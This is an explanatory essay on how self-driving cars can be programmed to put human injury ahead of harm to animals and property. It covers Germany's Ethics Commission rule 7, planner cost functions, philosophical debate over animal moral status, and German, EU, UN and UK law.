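# Programming Self-Driving Cars to Put Human Injury Before Damage to Animals and Property

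## What does the German rule say, and how does a self-driving car choose its path?

Self-driving cars, also called automated vehicles, are cars in which software does the steering, accelerating and braking. Like human drivers, they sometimes cannot avoid every risk of harm. Suppose a dog runs into the road, too close for the car to stop. The car can stay in its lane and hit the dog, swerve into a parked car, or steer towards the pavement, where someone is walking. A human driver would react by reflex, but the software follows instructions written beforehand, so someone has to decide how much a dog, a parked car and a pedestrian each count.

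Germany was early to issue official guidelines for programming automated vehicles. Its transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, set up the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving in 2016 to write them, as the Karlsruhe research institute ITAS reported in *Ethics committee on automated driving* (2016). The fourteen members worked under Udo Di Fabio, a law professor in Bonn and former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. They included philosophers, lawyers, a Daimler board member, Volkswagen's head of research and development, the president of a motoring club, a consumer advocate and an auxiliary bishop. In June 2017 the commission published twenty rules, which did not have the force of a statute, under the title *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*.

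Rule 7 covers cases like the dog. It gives top priority to protecting human life when a dangerous situation cannot be avoided despite every technical precaution. Programmers must therefore make the system "accept damage to animals or property in a conflict" if this prevents personal injury, "within the constraints of what is technologically feasible".

The rule is narrower than "people first" in that it covers only unavoidable collisions, where every path still physically open to the vehicle ends in a collision or a serious risk of one. It is broader in that it covers any personal injury, so on a plain reading, sparing a pedestrian a broken wrist takes priority over saving the life of the dog. It also requires only what is feasible, which was a real limit in 2017. A rule to prefer property damage is of little use if the car cannot tell which swerve will hurt somebody, and the Ethics Commission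 wrote in the same report that no system yet had all the information it would need to assess reliably what a given crash would do.

In the dog example, rule 7 excludes swerving onto the pavement but doesn't settle whether the car should hit the dog or the parked car. Under the commission's commentary, it should hit the parked car, because protecting highly developed animals takes priority over simple damage to property, provided that nobody gets hurt. But the collision can injure the passengers or anyone sitting in the parked car, so this condition will often not be met.

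Three other rules concern the same situation. Rule 5 requires designers to prevent such situations with better sensors and brakes, defensive driving, and limits on where the vehicle may operate. Under rule 8, a choice between one human life and another depends too much on the particular situation to be standardised, or to be programmed in a way that is beyond ethical question. Rule 9 forbids any distinction by personal features such as age or gender and forbids setting victims off against one another, though it allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Of the four, rule 7 is the closest to something a programmer could code, because it ranks one kind of harm above another.

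Three years earlier, an engineer had proposed much the same thing in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014). The paper suggested that the first ethical software for cars should follow a few widely agreed rules: injury is preferable to death, property damage is preferable to injury, and vulnerable road users come first. These rules do not mention animals. Where they conflict or give no answer, the car should "brake and evade".

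Goodall also argued that such rules were necessary because even very good sensors and software will not eliminate crashes. He gave the example of a car waiting at a red light, with queued vehicles on every side, while a distracted lorry driver approaches from behind. Even if the car sees everything and reacts instantly, it will still be hit. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state, meaning that a collision will follow whatever the machine does next. Goodall also pointed out that a human driver decides how to crash during the crash, while an automated vehicle follows logic that a programmer may have written years before. This makes the choice easier to criticise, but also easier to get right, because the programmer has time to think.

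### From sensors to a chosen path

The classic design splits the driving task into five stages: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control (Kapse, 2026, *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*). Information about the dog passes through all five.

Sensing collects raw measurements. On Waymo's robotaxis, according to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar uses laser light to measure the three-dimensional shape of the surroundings, cameras read signs and colours, and radar tracks speed and works through rain and fog. Perception then turns the measurements into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a velocity. At this stage the car labels a low, fast-moving shape as a dog, or mislabels it as something else.

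Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next several seconds. It has to give a range of possibilities, because a dog running left may stop or turn back. Planning uses that range to produce a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point. Most of the argument about rule 7 concerns the planner, the software that produces the trajectory. Control converts the chosen trajectory into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

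What happens inside a planner is easiest to see in one whose code is public. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a loop of four steps:

1. The planner generates many candidate trajectories. For each one it calculates the risk to every road user, where risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity.
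2. It sorts the candidates into four levels of validity. A trajectory that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk drops to a lower level, and the planner may use it only if nothing better exists.
3. It calculates a cost for each candidate in the best level that has any.
4. It selects the candidate with the lowest cost, drives it for a single time step, and starts again.

In ordinary driving, the cost in step 3 adds up risk, comfort and progress towards the destination. When no valid trajectory is left, the planner counts only risk. Because of the last step, the car makes a series of small choices, each with slightly newer information, rather than a single decision to hit the dog. The dog may well get out of the way between one choice and the next.

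Many newer systems learn to drive from data and have no hand-written planner of this kind. In 2024, Tesla replaced thousands of lines of rule-based driving code with a single neural network that turns camera images into vehicle controls, according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026). In a common training method the paper describes, the network first learns to imitate good human drivers and is then rewarded for things like larger safety margins and smoother driving. Developers would have to use these examples and rewards to teach the network to put people before property.

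Explicit scoring remains more common after this change than one might expect. Guan, Liu and colleagues report in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) that trajectories have become the dominant output in research on learned driving, partly because engineers can check a trajectory for collisions and cannot easily check a bare steering command. Some learned planners, such as *DriveSuprim* (2025), choose from a set of candidates, much as hand-written planners do. Waymo combines several of these methods. According to its post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a learned model trained in simulation with rewards and penalties generates trajectories, and a separate onboard layer then verifies them. The checks include hard physical limits and traffic laws. An engineer could therefore put rule 7 in a learned system's training reward, its score or its final check.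 Waymo's two posts don't give the size of the penalty for hitting a person, a dog or a bumper.

### Costs, weights and constraints

A cost function is a formula that gives each option a number, so that the planner can choose the option with the lowest one. The simplest useful example comes from two Stanford engineers, Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*. Their car should stay close to a desired path without jerking the wheel:

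J = C₁ · Σ e(i)² + C₂ · Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

Here e(i) is the distance between the car and the desired path at point i, and δ(j) is the steering angle at time step j. The left-hand sum grows as the car strays from the path, and the right-hand sum grows as it steers more. C₁ and C₂ are the weights by which the formula multiplies the two sums.

Some made-up numbers show how much the weights matter. Trajectory A follows the path closely, with a summed squared error of 0.1, but needs 20 degrees of steering changes. Trajectory B follows it less closely, with an error of 0.9, but needs only 4 degrees. With C₁ at 10 and C₂ at 0.1, the weighted total is 3 for A and 9.4 for B, so the car picks A, which has the lower total. If the programmer gives steering changes more weight by raising C₂ to 1, the totals become 21 for A and 13 for B, so the car picks B.

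Nothing in this formula refers to dogs or pedestrians. One way to include them is to add a term for risk. The planner in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) adds a weighted risk term to the penalty for straying from the planned route and speed. The term has three versions: the risk to the car, the risk to other road users, or the average of both.

A risk term alone does not give people priority, though. The dog example shows this with just two options and, again, invented numbers. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 90 percent chance of hitting the dog. If it steers towards the pavement, it has a 10 percent chance of hitting the pedestrian. A cost function that assigns 1 to any collision gives these options costs of 0.9 and 0.1, so the car steers towards the pedestrian. If hitting a person is assigned 100 instead, steering towards the pavement has a cost of 10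 and the car stays in its lane. The second function is called an asymmetric cost function because it gives some harms or errors a higher cost than others. Rule 7 requires at least some asymmetry of this sort, but how much is harder to say because the rule doesn't mention probabilities. It leaves open whether a one-in-a-million chance of a bruise should still outweigh the near-certain death of a dog.

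The other way to set priorities is through constraints. A hard constraint is a condition that no chosen trajectory may break, however well the trajectory scores otherwise. A soft constraint is one that the planner may break, at a high penalty, when nothing else is possible. Gerdes and Thornton compared the two in a simulation of a two-lane road with a shoulder, where an obstacle blocks the car's lane. The car can brake to a stop or go round on either side. With hard constraints on both lane boundaries, it stops behind the obstacle and stays there, which makes the obstruction larger for the next driver. With soft constraints, it can pass. In a zone that permits overtaking, the programmer sets a low penalty for crossing the centre line, and a separate constraint against collisions keeps the car from pulling out in front of oncoming traffic.

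In an unavoidable collision, the planner has separate constraints against hitting the dog, the parked car and the pedestrian, and no trajectory satisfies all three. Mathematicians call such a problem infeasible. The car must still do something, so engineers commonly write these constraints to hold whenever they can and to impose very large penalties when they can't. The relative size of those penalties then determines what the car hits. A planner of this design would implement rule 7 through those relative sizes.

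### Choosing a path and naming an object

The discussion so far assumes that the planner has the correct label for the dog. In practice the label is an estimate, and labeling can also introduce asymmetry.

Many driving systems label a camera image pixel by pixel. For each pixel, a neural network gives a probability for every class it knows, such as road, car or person, and by default the software picks the most probable class. Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), some of them at Volkswagen, pointed out in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules* that this default isn't neutral, because it is the best policy only if every confusion is equally bad. Mistaking a person for road then counts the same as mistaking road for a person, although the first error may kill someone and the second causes a needless emergency stop. They studied an alternative that assigns a cost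 to each kind of confusion and picks the class with the lowest expected cost.

Suppose the network rates a low shape as 70 percent likely to be a dog and 30 percent likely to be a crouching child. The default label is "dog". Now suppose a miss (failing to recognise a person who is there) carries a penalty of 10, and a false alarm (reacting to a person who is not there) carries a penalty of 1. Calling the shape a dog has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 10 = 3, and calling it a child has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The label therefore changes to "child", though the network's probabilities haven't changed. If this happens with every doubtful shape, the car will also brake for many dogs, bins and shadows as if they were children.

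The planner's weights can't correct a wrong label. If perception labels a child as a dog, the planner will treat the child as a dog, even if it weights a person a million times more heavily than a dog. The planner could do better if it received the probabilities, because a 30 percent chance of a child, multiplied by a large weight, would dominate the calculation. But Kapse notes that perception modules typically pass on only a box around the object and a single class label, without the probabilities.

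## Why should people come before animals and property?

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving stated this priority in Rule 7 and gave its reasons in part IV of the same document. It started from the view that protecting human life is a *summum bonum*, the highest good, and has "unconditional priority" where harm is unavoidable. The commission concluded that a vehicle should always damage property rather than injure a person, at least where the consequences of that damage can be assessed.

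The commission moved from life to injury without explaining the step. Most people would agree that a pedestrian's life matters more than a parked car, but it doesn't follow that her bruised shin does too. The most likely justification is that a planner can seldom predict whether a collision will bruise a pedestrian or kill her, so a car can only protect lives by avoiding any collision with a person. This argument seems right for now, but it will get weaker as the planner's predictions improve.

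### Lowering everyone's risk in advance

The commission also made an argument that grew out of a court case and doesn't depend on a scale of values. Germany's Aviation Security Act would have allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people for other potential victims, because this degrades them to mere instruments. A carmaker that decides in advance what its cars will hit might seem to do something similar.

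The Ethics Commission answered that the people aboard the airliner are identifiable, but a carmaker doesn't know whom its rule will hurt, because its programmers work from probabilities about future crashes. Programming a car to accept property damage to avoid injury, and injury to avoid death, could therefore respect the guarantee of human dignity in Article 1 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, if it reduces the risk to every road user equally. The commission compared this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few of the people who receive it. Nobody knows beforehand who they will be, so everyone, including those few, has reason to want the programme.

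In an imaginary town of 100,000 people, a self-driving car has to hit either a pedestrian or an empty parked car twenty times a year. If the software gives the two equal weight, cars hit about ten pedestrians a year, and each resident has about a one in 10,000 chance of being hit each year. If the software follows rule 7, cars hit no pedestrians in these situations and wreck about ten more parked cars. Every resident is safer, including the owners of the wrecked cars, and insurance can spread the cost of the damage.

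Rule 7 avoids the dispute over trading one life for another because it accepts damage to property without requiring anyone to die for someone else's benefit. A rule to hit the smaller group would lower the total number of casualties, but it could put a person who usually walks alone in more danger than before. Rule 9 allows programming that reduces the number of injuries, but the commission made this conditional on everyone's risk falling equally. Its members could not agree about cases where several people are already in imminent danger, but rule 7 holds whichever side is right.

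It does need an option that endangers nobody, though. When there are people at risk on both sides, rule 7 gives no answer.

The argument also doesn't cover the dog. Each resident of the town gives up a little security of property and gets some bodily safety in return, but the dog faces more risk and gets nothing. The commission therefore needed a separate claim about the status of animals.

### Animals above property

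The Ethics Commission started from the intuition that people treat highly developed animals differently from things, and gave sentience, the capacity to feel sensations such as pain or pleasure, as the reason. In its view, sentience makes animals worthy of protection and gives humans a duty to keep them from harm, but does not give animals the same status as humans. The Commission therefore puts people first in the dog example, then highly developed animals, and then "simple (calculable) damage to property".

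German law similarly places animals between people and property. Article 20a of the Basic Law makes protecting animals a task of the state. Under section 90a of the Civil Code, animals are not things, although the rules for things still apply to them with the necessary changes. The commission cited both provisions as evidence that animals have a status of their own. It also cited the principle in section 1 of the Animal Welfare Act that animals should not be harmed and should be spared pain and suffering. These provisions are good evidence that a dog has a higher status than a parked car in German law. They don't show how much higher, which a programmer would need to know because almost any swerve that saves a dog puts somebody at some small risk.

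The commission didn't define "highly developed" either. A definition might look like the five levels that the Yale philosopher Shelly Kagan sketches, only as an illustration, in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*: dolphins, whales, squid and great apes at the top; then dogs, pigs and parrots; then rabbits, cows and squirrels; then other birds, fish and reptiles; and finally insects and spiders. A planner could use categories that coarse if the car's perception system can distinguish a dog from a rabbit. But a programmer who drew the line just below dogs and pigs would leave out cows, which is hard to reconcile with an animal welfare law that plainly protects them.

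The phrase "simple (calculable)" is easier to interpret. A dented door, for example, has a repair cost that can be calculated, and the damage harms no one else. The commission may have been thinking of two of its own examples, in which the property damage is neither simple nor calculable.

### When damaged property injures people later

The Ethics Commission raised two examples against its own rule 7. In one, damage to property causes a road tanker to spill its oil. In the other, the damage brings down the power grid of a metropolitan region. A car that swerves away from a pedestrian and into the tanker has obeyed the rule, but many people may be hurt afterwards, such as drivers who skid on the oil. The Commission conceded that no general rule can cover every situation, and that a car can't systematically minimise injuries unless it estimates how property damage will later affect people.

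Neither example counts against putting people first. They show that a collision classed as property damage can still lead to people getting hurt. A planner that could account for the later injuries from hitting the tanker would avoid it to protect people, which is the same ranking applied with better information.

The commission kept the rule anyway. It preferred a technically feasible solution, with the greatest potential to reduce accidents in most cases, to one that nobody could yet build. The strength of this reply depends on how often cases like the tankers occur and how much harm they do. Suppose rule 7 prevents one injury each time it applies, but one time in 10,000 it also sets off a disaster. Then the rule does more good than harm unless the average disaster injures more than 10,000 people. These numbers are invented, but with similar ones, an oil spill would injure far too few people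 to reverse the result, though a long blackout in a large city might injure enough.

The reply's weakness is that it covers only two options, a rule without exceptions and a complete forecast of every crash. There are many options in between. For example, a car could treat a short list of objects, such as tankers and electrical substations, as if they had people inside. A camera can read the orange hazard plates that tankers carry in Europe, and a map can mark substations.

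Kagan describes a structure like this for moral rules in general. A rule against harming the innocent is worth having because people are bad at calculating the consequences of each act. It should still give way above some threshold, because people can judge much more reliably that a case is exceptional when enough is at stake. A petrol tanker is among the easiest exceptional cases to recognise. So the commission was right to prefer a workable rule to a perfect but unworkable one, but its reply supports rule 7 as a default, which could still have a list of exceptions.

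### A minor injury against vast damage

Suppose there are no later victims, and a slow-moving car must either brush against a pedestrian, who will have a sore arm for a week, or roll into a display of antique glass worth several million euros. Rule 7 requires the car to hit the glass.

Gerdes and Thornton anticipated this objection to their own proposal of three rules, in order of priority. The vehicle should not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not collide with another vehicle, except to avoid hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not collide with any other object, except to avoid hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle. They admitted that a minor injury to a pedestrian could cost society less than significant property damage. But unavoidable collisions should be very rare, and they thought society might accept some suboptimal outcomes in return for the "clarity and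 comfort" of vehicles that visibly give human life priority. The rules also require much less of the software, because it has to sort objects into categories but doesn't have to calculate injuries.

Clarity counts in the rule's favour, but a bad rule can be just as clear, so two other reasons matter more. First, the planner can't reliably predict that an injury will be minor, since a pedestrian who gets a sore arm may also fall and hit her head. Second, money can replace most of what a car destroys, but it can't undo an injury to someone's wrist. The objection still has force only where the planner can reliably predict that the injury will be slight and the damage enormous. Such cases must be rare, and the antique glass example is contrived, because a car moving slowly enough to guarantee a slight injury will seldom do enormous damage.

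However, the simplicity of these three rules is bad for animals. A dog is not a pedestrian, a cyclist or a vehicle, so the rules treat it as an "other object", along with lamp posts and kerbs. The car would have to run over the dog to avoid scraping an empty parked car, although the commission wanted it to scrape the parked car instead.

### Singer's objection

Peter Singer, a bioethicist at Princeton, is probably the best-known advocate of counting animals' interests. In *Self-driving cars and AI ethics*, Singer and Tse (2023) asked whether programmers should make cars avoid animals and, if so, which ones. They pointed out that all vertebrates and some invertebrates are sentient and are liable to suffer if a car hits them without killing them instantly. In *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?*, Berk (2024) reported that Singer wants cars to minimise harm to all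 animals, human and nonhuman. Singer worries that programmers will be "speciesist", meaning biased towards humans and their companion animals.

This rests on the principle that similar interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them. If a dog's pain is as bad as a pedestrian's, it counts for as much. The principle doesn't make all lives equally valuable, because a person and a dog have different things to lose. Michael (1997), in *Environmental Egalitarianism and ‘Who do you Save?’ Dilemmas*, used Singer's work to separate these two ideas in a lifeboat case, where someone must save either a human or a dog. One can owe both of them equal treatment without holding that their lives are equally valuable. So when a car must kill either a dog or a person, someone who accepts Singer's principle can still choose to kill the dog, as rule 7 requires.

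Singer's principle conflicts with rule 7 when the human injury is small. Under the rule, a car must run over a dog, which may take hours to die of a crushed pelvis, if this spares a pedestrian a sprained wrist. The same holds for ten dogs or a flock of sheep. This is very hard to defend on Singer's principle, because the animals' suffering is plainly the greater harm.

A common response is that duties to humans override duties to animals. Coghlan, Parker and Lederman (2026), in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, argue that this does not justify ignoring animals in practice. An animal can matter a great deal without being a human's equal, and harming it requires a much stronger reason than convenience. They add that protecting animals often requires little or no sacrifice from humans.

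Rule 7 is compatible with most of this, since a personal injury is more than an inconvenience. But the rule gives people priority only when it prevents injury, so it doesn't justify a car running over a dog to spare the passengers an uncomfortable jolt or save them a minute.

### The case for human priority

Kagan offers one of the most developed defences of human priority against Singer. He argues that the features that make a being matter morally come in degrees, and that those who have more of them should count for more unless there is some special explanation to the contrary. People have more of these features than dogs, and dogs have more than fish, so a dog's pain counts, but less than the same pain in a person. Kagan still thinks animals count for far more than people ordinarily acknowledge, and he calls the way people treat them now "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions".

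The review essay *All Animals Are Equal, But Some More Than Others?* (2020) rejects two premises of this view: that moral standing ultimately rests on agency, roughly the capacity to act on one's own aims, and that giving animals equal status would demand too much of people.

A more awkward problem for rule 7 is that capacities also differ between humans. Kagan accepts that people with very severe cognitive impairments may have a lower status than other people, though he thinks the fact that they could have been persons in the full sense raises it somewhat. Rule 9 forbids a car to make any distinction by mental constitution. His theory can be reconciled with that rule, because it holds that moral rules have to suit the agents who will use them, and that agents who can't judge individual capacities reliably should work with a few broad levels. A car can't judge these capacities from a lidar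 scan, so it should put all humans on the same level.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams avoided the problem by not appealing to capacities. In his essay "The Human Prejudice" (summarised in the study notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*), he argued that being human is itself a reason for humans to give one another special concern. This covers every human being and so fits rule 9 exactly, but it can also be criticised as group bias. The philosopher Julian Savulescu objected that Williams underestimates how much speciesism resembles racism and sexism, ignores how arbitrary species membership is, and relies on a disputable theory of what reasons are. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defended Williams on all these points.

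Kagan's argument is more persuasive for someone who isn't already partial to humans, while Williams's fits the German rules better. But neither justifies the commission's "unconditional priority". If a dog's pain counts for less than a person's but still counts, enough of it will outweigh a person's sprained wrist. And special concern for one's own kind doesn't normally extend to sparing them a bruise when that means agony for someone else.

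A view that Kagan mentions in passing comes closer to giving people unconditional priority. On this view, people have rights, such as the right not to be harmed, while for animals only the overall consequences matter. A programmer could then refuse to let the combined suffering of many animals justify hitting a person. Kagan considers the view possible but not especially likely. He also thinks the right not to be harmed has a threshold beyond which it can be overridden, so even this view wouldn't make the priority unconditional.

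### Ranking and strictness

Few people in this debate dispute the ranking, at least when both human and animal lives are at stake. Joan Dunayer is an exception. According to *Animal welfare. The neverending debate*, she wrote in her 2004 book *Speciesism* that someone who can save either a puppy or a child from a burning building should flip a coin. Singer's principle also conflicts with the ranking, but in a narrower set of cases, where a person and an animal face the same amount of pain. It gives neither priority in those cases, whereas rule 7 favours the person.

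Most of the other objections are about whether any injury to a person, however slight, outweighs any amount of harm to animals or property. Examples include the sore arm and the antique glass, the sprained wrist and the flock of sheep, and very small probabilities of injury. Someone can raise all of these objections and still agree that people come first when the harms are comparable. The tanker and the power grid belong in neither group, because the disagreement in those cases is about which option injures more people.

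Tom Regan, who developed the best-known theory of animal rights, wrote in a letter to The New York Review of Books that it would not be wrong to throw a million dogs overboard to save four humans in a lifeboat. His reason was that death would be a greater harm to each of the humans than to any of the dogs. His conclusion sounds at least as strict as rule 7, which shows how easy it is to confuse ranking harms with giving people strict priority. According to the course notes *Jamieson (pp. 116-20) on Regan’s Rights Theory*, he measures the harm of death by the number and variety of opportunities for satisfaction it cuts off. The notes also raise the question of whether he can still claim that humans and animals have equal inherent worth.

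Regan also accepted the reverse, that it would not be wrong to throw a million humans overboard to save one dog if death were the lesser harm for each human. By the same reasoning, a dog about to die has more to lose than a pedestrian about to sprain her wrist, so the car should spare the dog. Although Regan would drown a million dogs to save four people, he would therefore reject rule 7 as the commission wrote it.

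Allegri (2021), in *Unitarianism or Hierarchical Approach for Moral Status?*, argues that the choice between equal and unequal moral status matters less in practice than it seems. This is largely true for a self-driving car. A planner built on Singer's principle and one built on Kagan's would both normally kill a dog rather than a person, and both could allow a person to be bruised to spare a dog a slow death. Their choices would differ for some injuries between these extremes, perhaps a broken wrist. To program either planner, an engineer would need to know how serious a human injury has to be before it outweighs a dog's life. Neither philosopher gives a figure, which is one reason researchers have turned to surveys of moral judgement.

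Singer would accept less than his principle requires. He told Berk that, as a pragmatist, he prefers cars biased towards humans and their companion animals to cars programmed with no concern for animals. But he does not want to leave the decision to the market, and thinks expert advice and regulation should guide it.

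## Does any law require this priority?

German law requires this priority, up to a point. The commission's rules were only recommendations, but in 2021 parliament drew on them for the Autonomous Driving Act, which added new sections to the Road Traffic Act. The new act allows driverless cars on public roads in officially approved operating areas. Its wording appears in the federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), which parliament passed almost unchanged.

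Under section 1e(2), number 2, a driverless car needs an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

- It aims to avoid and reduce damage.
- If it cannot avoid harming one legal interest or another, it takes their importance into account, and protecting human life has the highest priority.
- If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it does not weight them further by personal characteristics.

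A legal interest (*Rechtsgut*) is anything the law protects, such as life, health or property. The government's explanatory memorandum cites the commission's rule 7 as the source of the second condition, but the two texts differ.

| Rule 7 (2017) | Section 1e(2), number 2 (2021) |
|---|---|
| Applies when a dangerous situation proves unavoidable despite every technical precaution | Applies when the car cannot avoid harming one legal interest or another |
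| Gives human life top priority in the balancing of legal interests | Does the same |
| Requires the system to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents personal injury | Has no equivalent |
| Limits the duty to what is technologically feasible | Has no equivalent |

According to the memorandum, the government kept the wording general because a law that tried to settle individual dilemmas would always have gaps. It preferred a framework for setting "programming parameters". That is a fair reason for not writing the tanker or the power grid into a statute, but it doesn't explain why the sentence on animals, property and personal injury was removed, since it was already general.

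### A sore arm and the antique glass

The missing sentence matters most when the injury is small. Under Rule 7, the car must hit the antique glass if that spares a pedestrian a sore arm. The act doesn't clearly require this, because a sore arm threatens nobody's life. The "highest priority" therefore doesn't apply, and the car only has to take the importance of each interest into account.

Two points in the memorandum favour the pedestrian. It ties the provision to Article 2(2) of the Basic Law, which protects physical integrity as well as life, and it states that any weighing of interests must consider the points the commission raised, including personal injury. But German law doesn't usually compare interests by kind alone. Section 34 of the Criminal Code, the necessity defence, justifies harming one interest to save a much weightier one, taking into account the degree of danger to each.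 By that method, enormous damage could outweigh a very slight injury.

A later and more technical text, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), favours the pedestrian. It is the transport ministry's ordinance for putting the act into practice, and its first annex requires a driverless car to give the highest priority to the *safety* of all road users, uninvolved third parties and occupants. Safety is broader than life and plausibly covers a sore arm. An ordinance can't override a statute, but this one only has to fill a gap in the act. Together, the act and the ordinance come close to rule 7.

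They may also be more flexible than rule 7 about small probabilities. Section 3(8) of the ordinance requires a "risk weighing" that covers every affected legal interest. Since risk includes probability, a manufacturer could argue that a tiny chance of a bruise need not outweigh a dog's life. An authority could answer that "highest priority" allows no such exception. Neither text gives a probability threshold that would settle the disagreement.

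### Where animals appear

The act's three conditions don't mention animals, but section 3(8) of the ordinance does. It sets out three duties, which correspond closely to perception, prediction and planning:

1. The car must detect other road users, uninvolved third parties, animals and objects around it.
2. It must assess how they are behaving, predict what they will do next, and weigh the risks to all the legal interests involved.
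3. It must carry out a manoeuvre that fits the result, such as braking or swerving.

All these duties apply "according to the state of the art", a limit similar to rule 7's limit of feasibility. The ordinance was last amended in May 2026 and still contains them.

A German driverless car has to detect a dog and predict where it will run, but Section 3(8) does not settle whether the car should then hit the dog or a parked car, because it lists animals and objects without ranking them. A lawyer could reasonably argue that "the importance of the legal interests" favours the dog, citing the commission's commentary, which takes that view, and the constitutional duty to protect animals. However, a manufacturer that gave a dog and a bumper the same weight would not be breaking any explicit rule in these texts.

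The explicit duties to protect, by contrast, are about people. The annex requires the car to avoid collisions with "other road users and uninvolved third parties" if it can do so by emergency braking, or by a swerve that endangers nobody else. There is also a duty involving the technical supervisor, a person who can switch the car off remotely or approve a manoeuvre. If a fallen tree blocks the lane and the only way round crosses a solid line, for example, the car must stop and propose the manoeuvre, and the supervisor decides whether to allow it. The car must refuse if the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, but the act does not require it to refuse one that would endanger only an animal.

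### What the act leaves to manufacturers

The act doesn't settle what a car should do when people are at risk on both sides. Parliament adopted rule 9's ban on personal distinctions, but not its ban on setting victims off against one another. It also didn't require cars to save the larger group. The act therefore doesn't clearly forbid a manufacturer to program a car to steer towards one person instead of five, or to ignore the numbers.

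Critics of the law's silence argue that it leaves life-and-death decisions to private companies, although Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to protect life. They also point out that programmers need more precise rules than human drivers do, which may mean putting numbers in the law. Defenders usually cite human dignity and the commission's own disagreement about the hard cases.

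The demand for numbers is the part relevant to rule 7. That rule doesn't involve trading one life for another, so dignity is no obstacle to specifying numbers, yet the act is just as vague here. A planner gives human life the highest priority whether it weights a life a thousand or a billion times more heavily than a car. Planners with these two weights could drive very differently when the risk to a person is small.

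The ordinance did settle one question about priority between people. If a car can save its occupants' lives only by endangering the lives of people outside, it may not treat the people outside as less important. The ministry included this rule, which lawyers call the "Mercedes rule", after a Mercedes representative suggested that the company's cars would put their occupants first.

### Braking for a hedgehog

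German traffic law prioritized people over small animals long before anyone had to program a car to do so. Section 4(1) of the Road Traffic Regulations forbids drivers from braking hard without a compelling reason when there is traffic behind them. Courts have generally held that a small animal such as a hedgehog or a squirrel is not a compelling reason if another vehicle is close behind, because the driver behind may crash into the car and get hurt. A driver who brakes anyway may be liable for part of the damage, though the driver behind is usually liable for more because they followed too closely. Drivers may brake for small animals if the road behind is clear.

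A deer or a wild boar is different, because hitting one can injure the people in the car. The courts distinguish between large and small animals mainly because of this danger, and do not rank a deer above a hedgehog for its own sake.

Courts apply similar reasoning to swerving in insurance and rental disputes. In 1996 the Federal Court of Justice refused to make an insurer pay for a crash that followed a swerve to avoid a hare, because a sudden swerve endangers a car far more than a hare does. In 2007 it decided that a driver who had swerved a rental car to avoid a fox had not been grossly negligent. That decision concerned how badly the driver had misjudged an emergency, not the relative value of foxes and hares, and the court was willing to forgive a split-second reaction.

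These cases go further than rule 7 in one respect. The rule applies when damage to an animal *prevents* personal injury, which suggests a fairly definite choice. A driver who brakes for a hedgehog only makes an injury more likely, but the courts still count that against the driver. The priority applies only when someone is behind, though. A driverless car can continuously measure the gap behind it and work out how hard it can brake without causing a collision, so it could stop for many of the hedgehogs that a careful human would have to run over, without breaching section 4(1).

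### European, UN and British rules

EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets out the technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles. Its rules for critical situations require the system to detect the risk of colliding with other road users or with "a suddenly appearing obstacle (debris, lost load)". The system must then brake or steer to avoid foreseeable collisions and minimise safety risks to occupants and other road users. It may not weigh people by personal characteristics or put occupants' lives above those of people outside, and its strategy should consider how vulnerable each road user is.

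These rules do not explicitly rank people above property, but they come close in practice because the only risks they require the system to minimise are risks to people. A planner that gave property zero weight would meet that requirement, and it would always break antique glass rather than give someone a sore arm. It could also give animals zero weight. The rules for critical situations don't mention animals, so a dog would presumably count as a suddenly appearing obstacle, like a lost load. The EU text therefore supports the commission's ranking of people first, but does not include its ranking of animals above property.

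The regulation has had limited reach so far. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a report by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste), manufacturers could still use EU type approval for driverless cars only in small series of up to 1,500 vehicles as of May 2026. The report adds that no driverless system had reached German roads in significant numbers. With so few driverless cars in use, it is unsurprising that German lawyers have to argue about section 1e(2) mostly from its wording.

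A United Nations forum writes vehicle regulations for Europe, Japan and many other countries. It planned to vote in June 2026 on a regulation for automated driving systems in general, which would then take effect in early 2027 at the soonest. An existing regulation, number 157, covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. Like the EU rules, it sets a standard for the safety of people, requiring that these systems pose no unreasonable risk to the car's occupants or other road users.

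Britain instead requires the transport secretary to issue a statement of safety principles, under section 2 of its Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to improve road safety overall. The section doesn't mention animals or property. In June 2025 the government asked for evidence on what the principles should contain, and it planned to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027.

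Comparing the car with a careful and competent driver introduces the priority indirectly. Such a driver would scrape a parked car to avoid a child, and would not swerve into a cyclist to spare a squirrel. The comparison is least useful in an unavoidable collision, because drivers react by reflex and give a programmer little careful conduct to copy. If Britain wants a ranking for those cases, the statement of principles would be the natural place for it.

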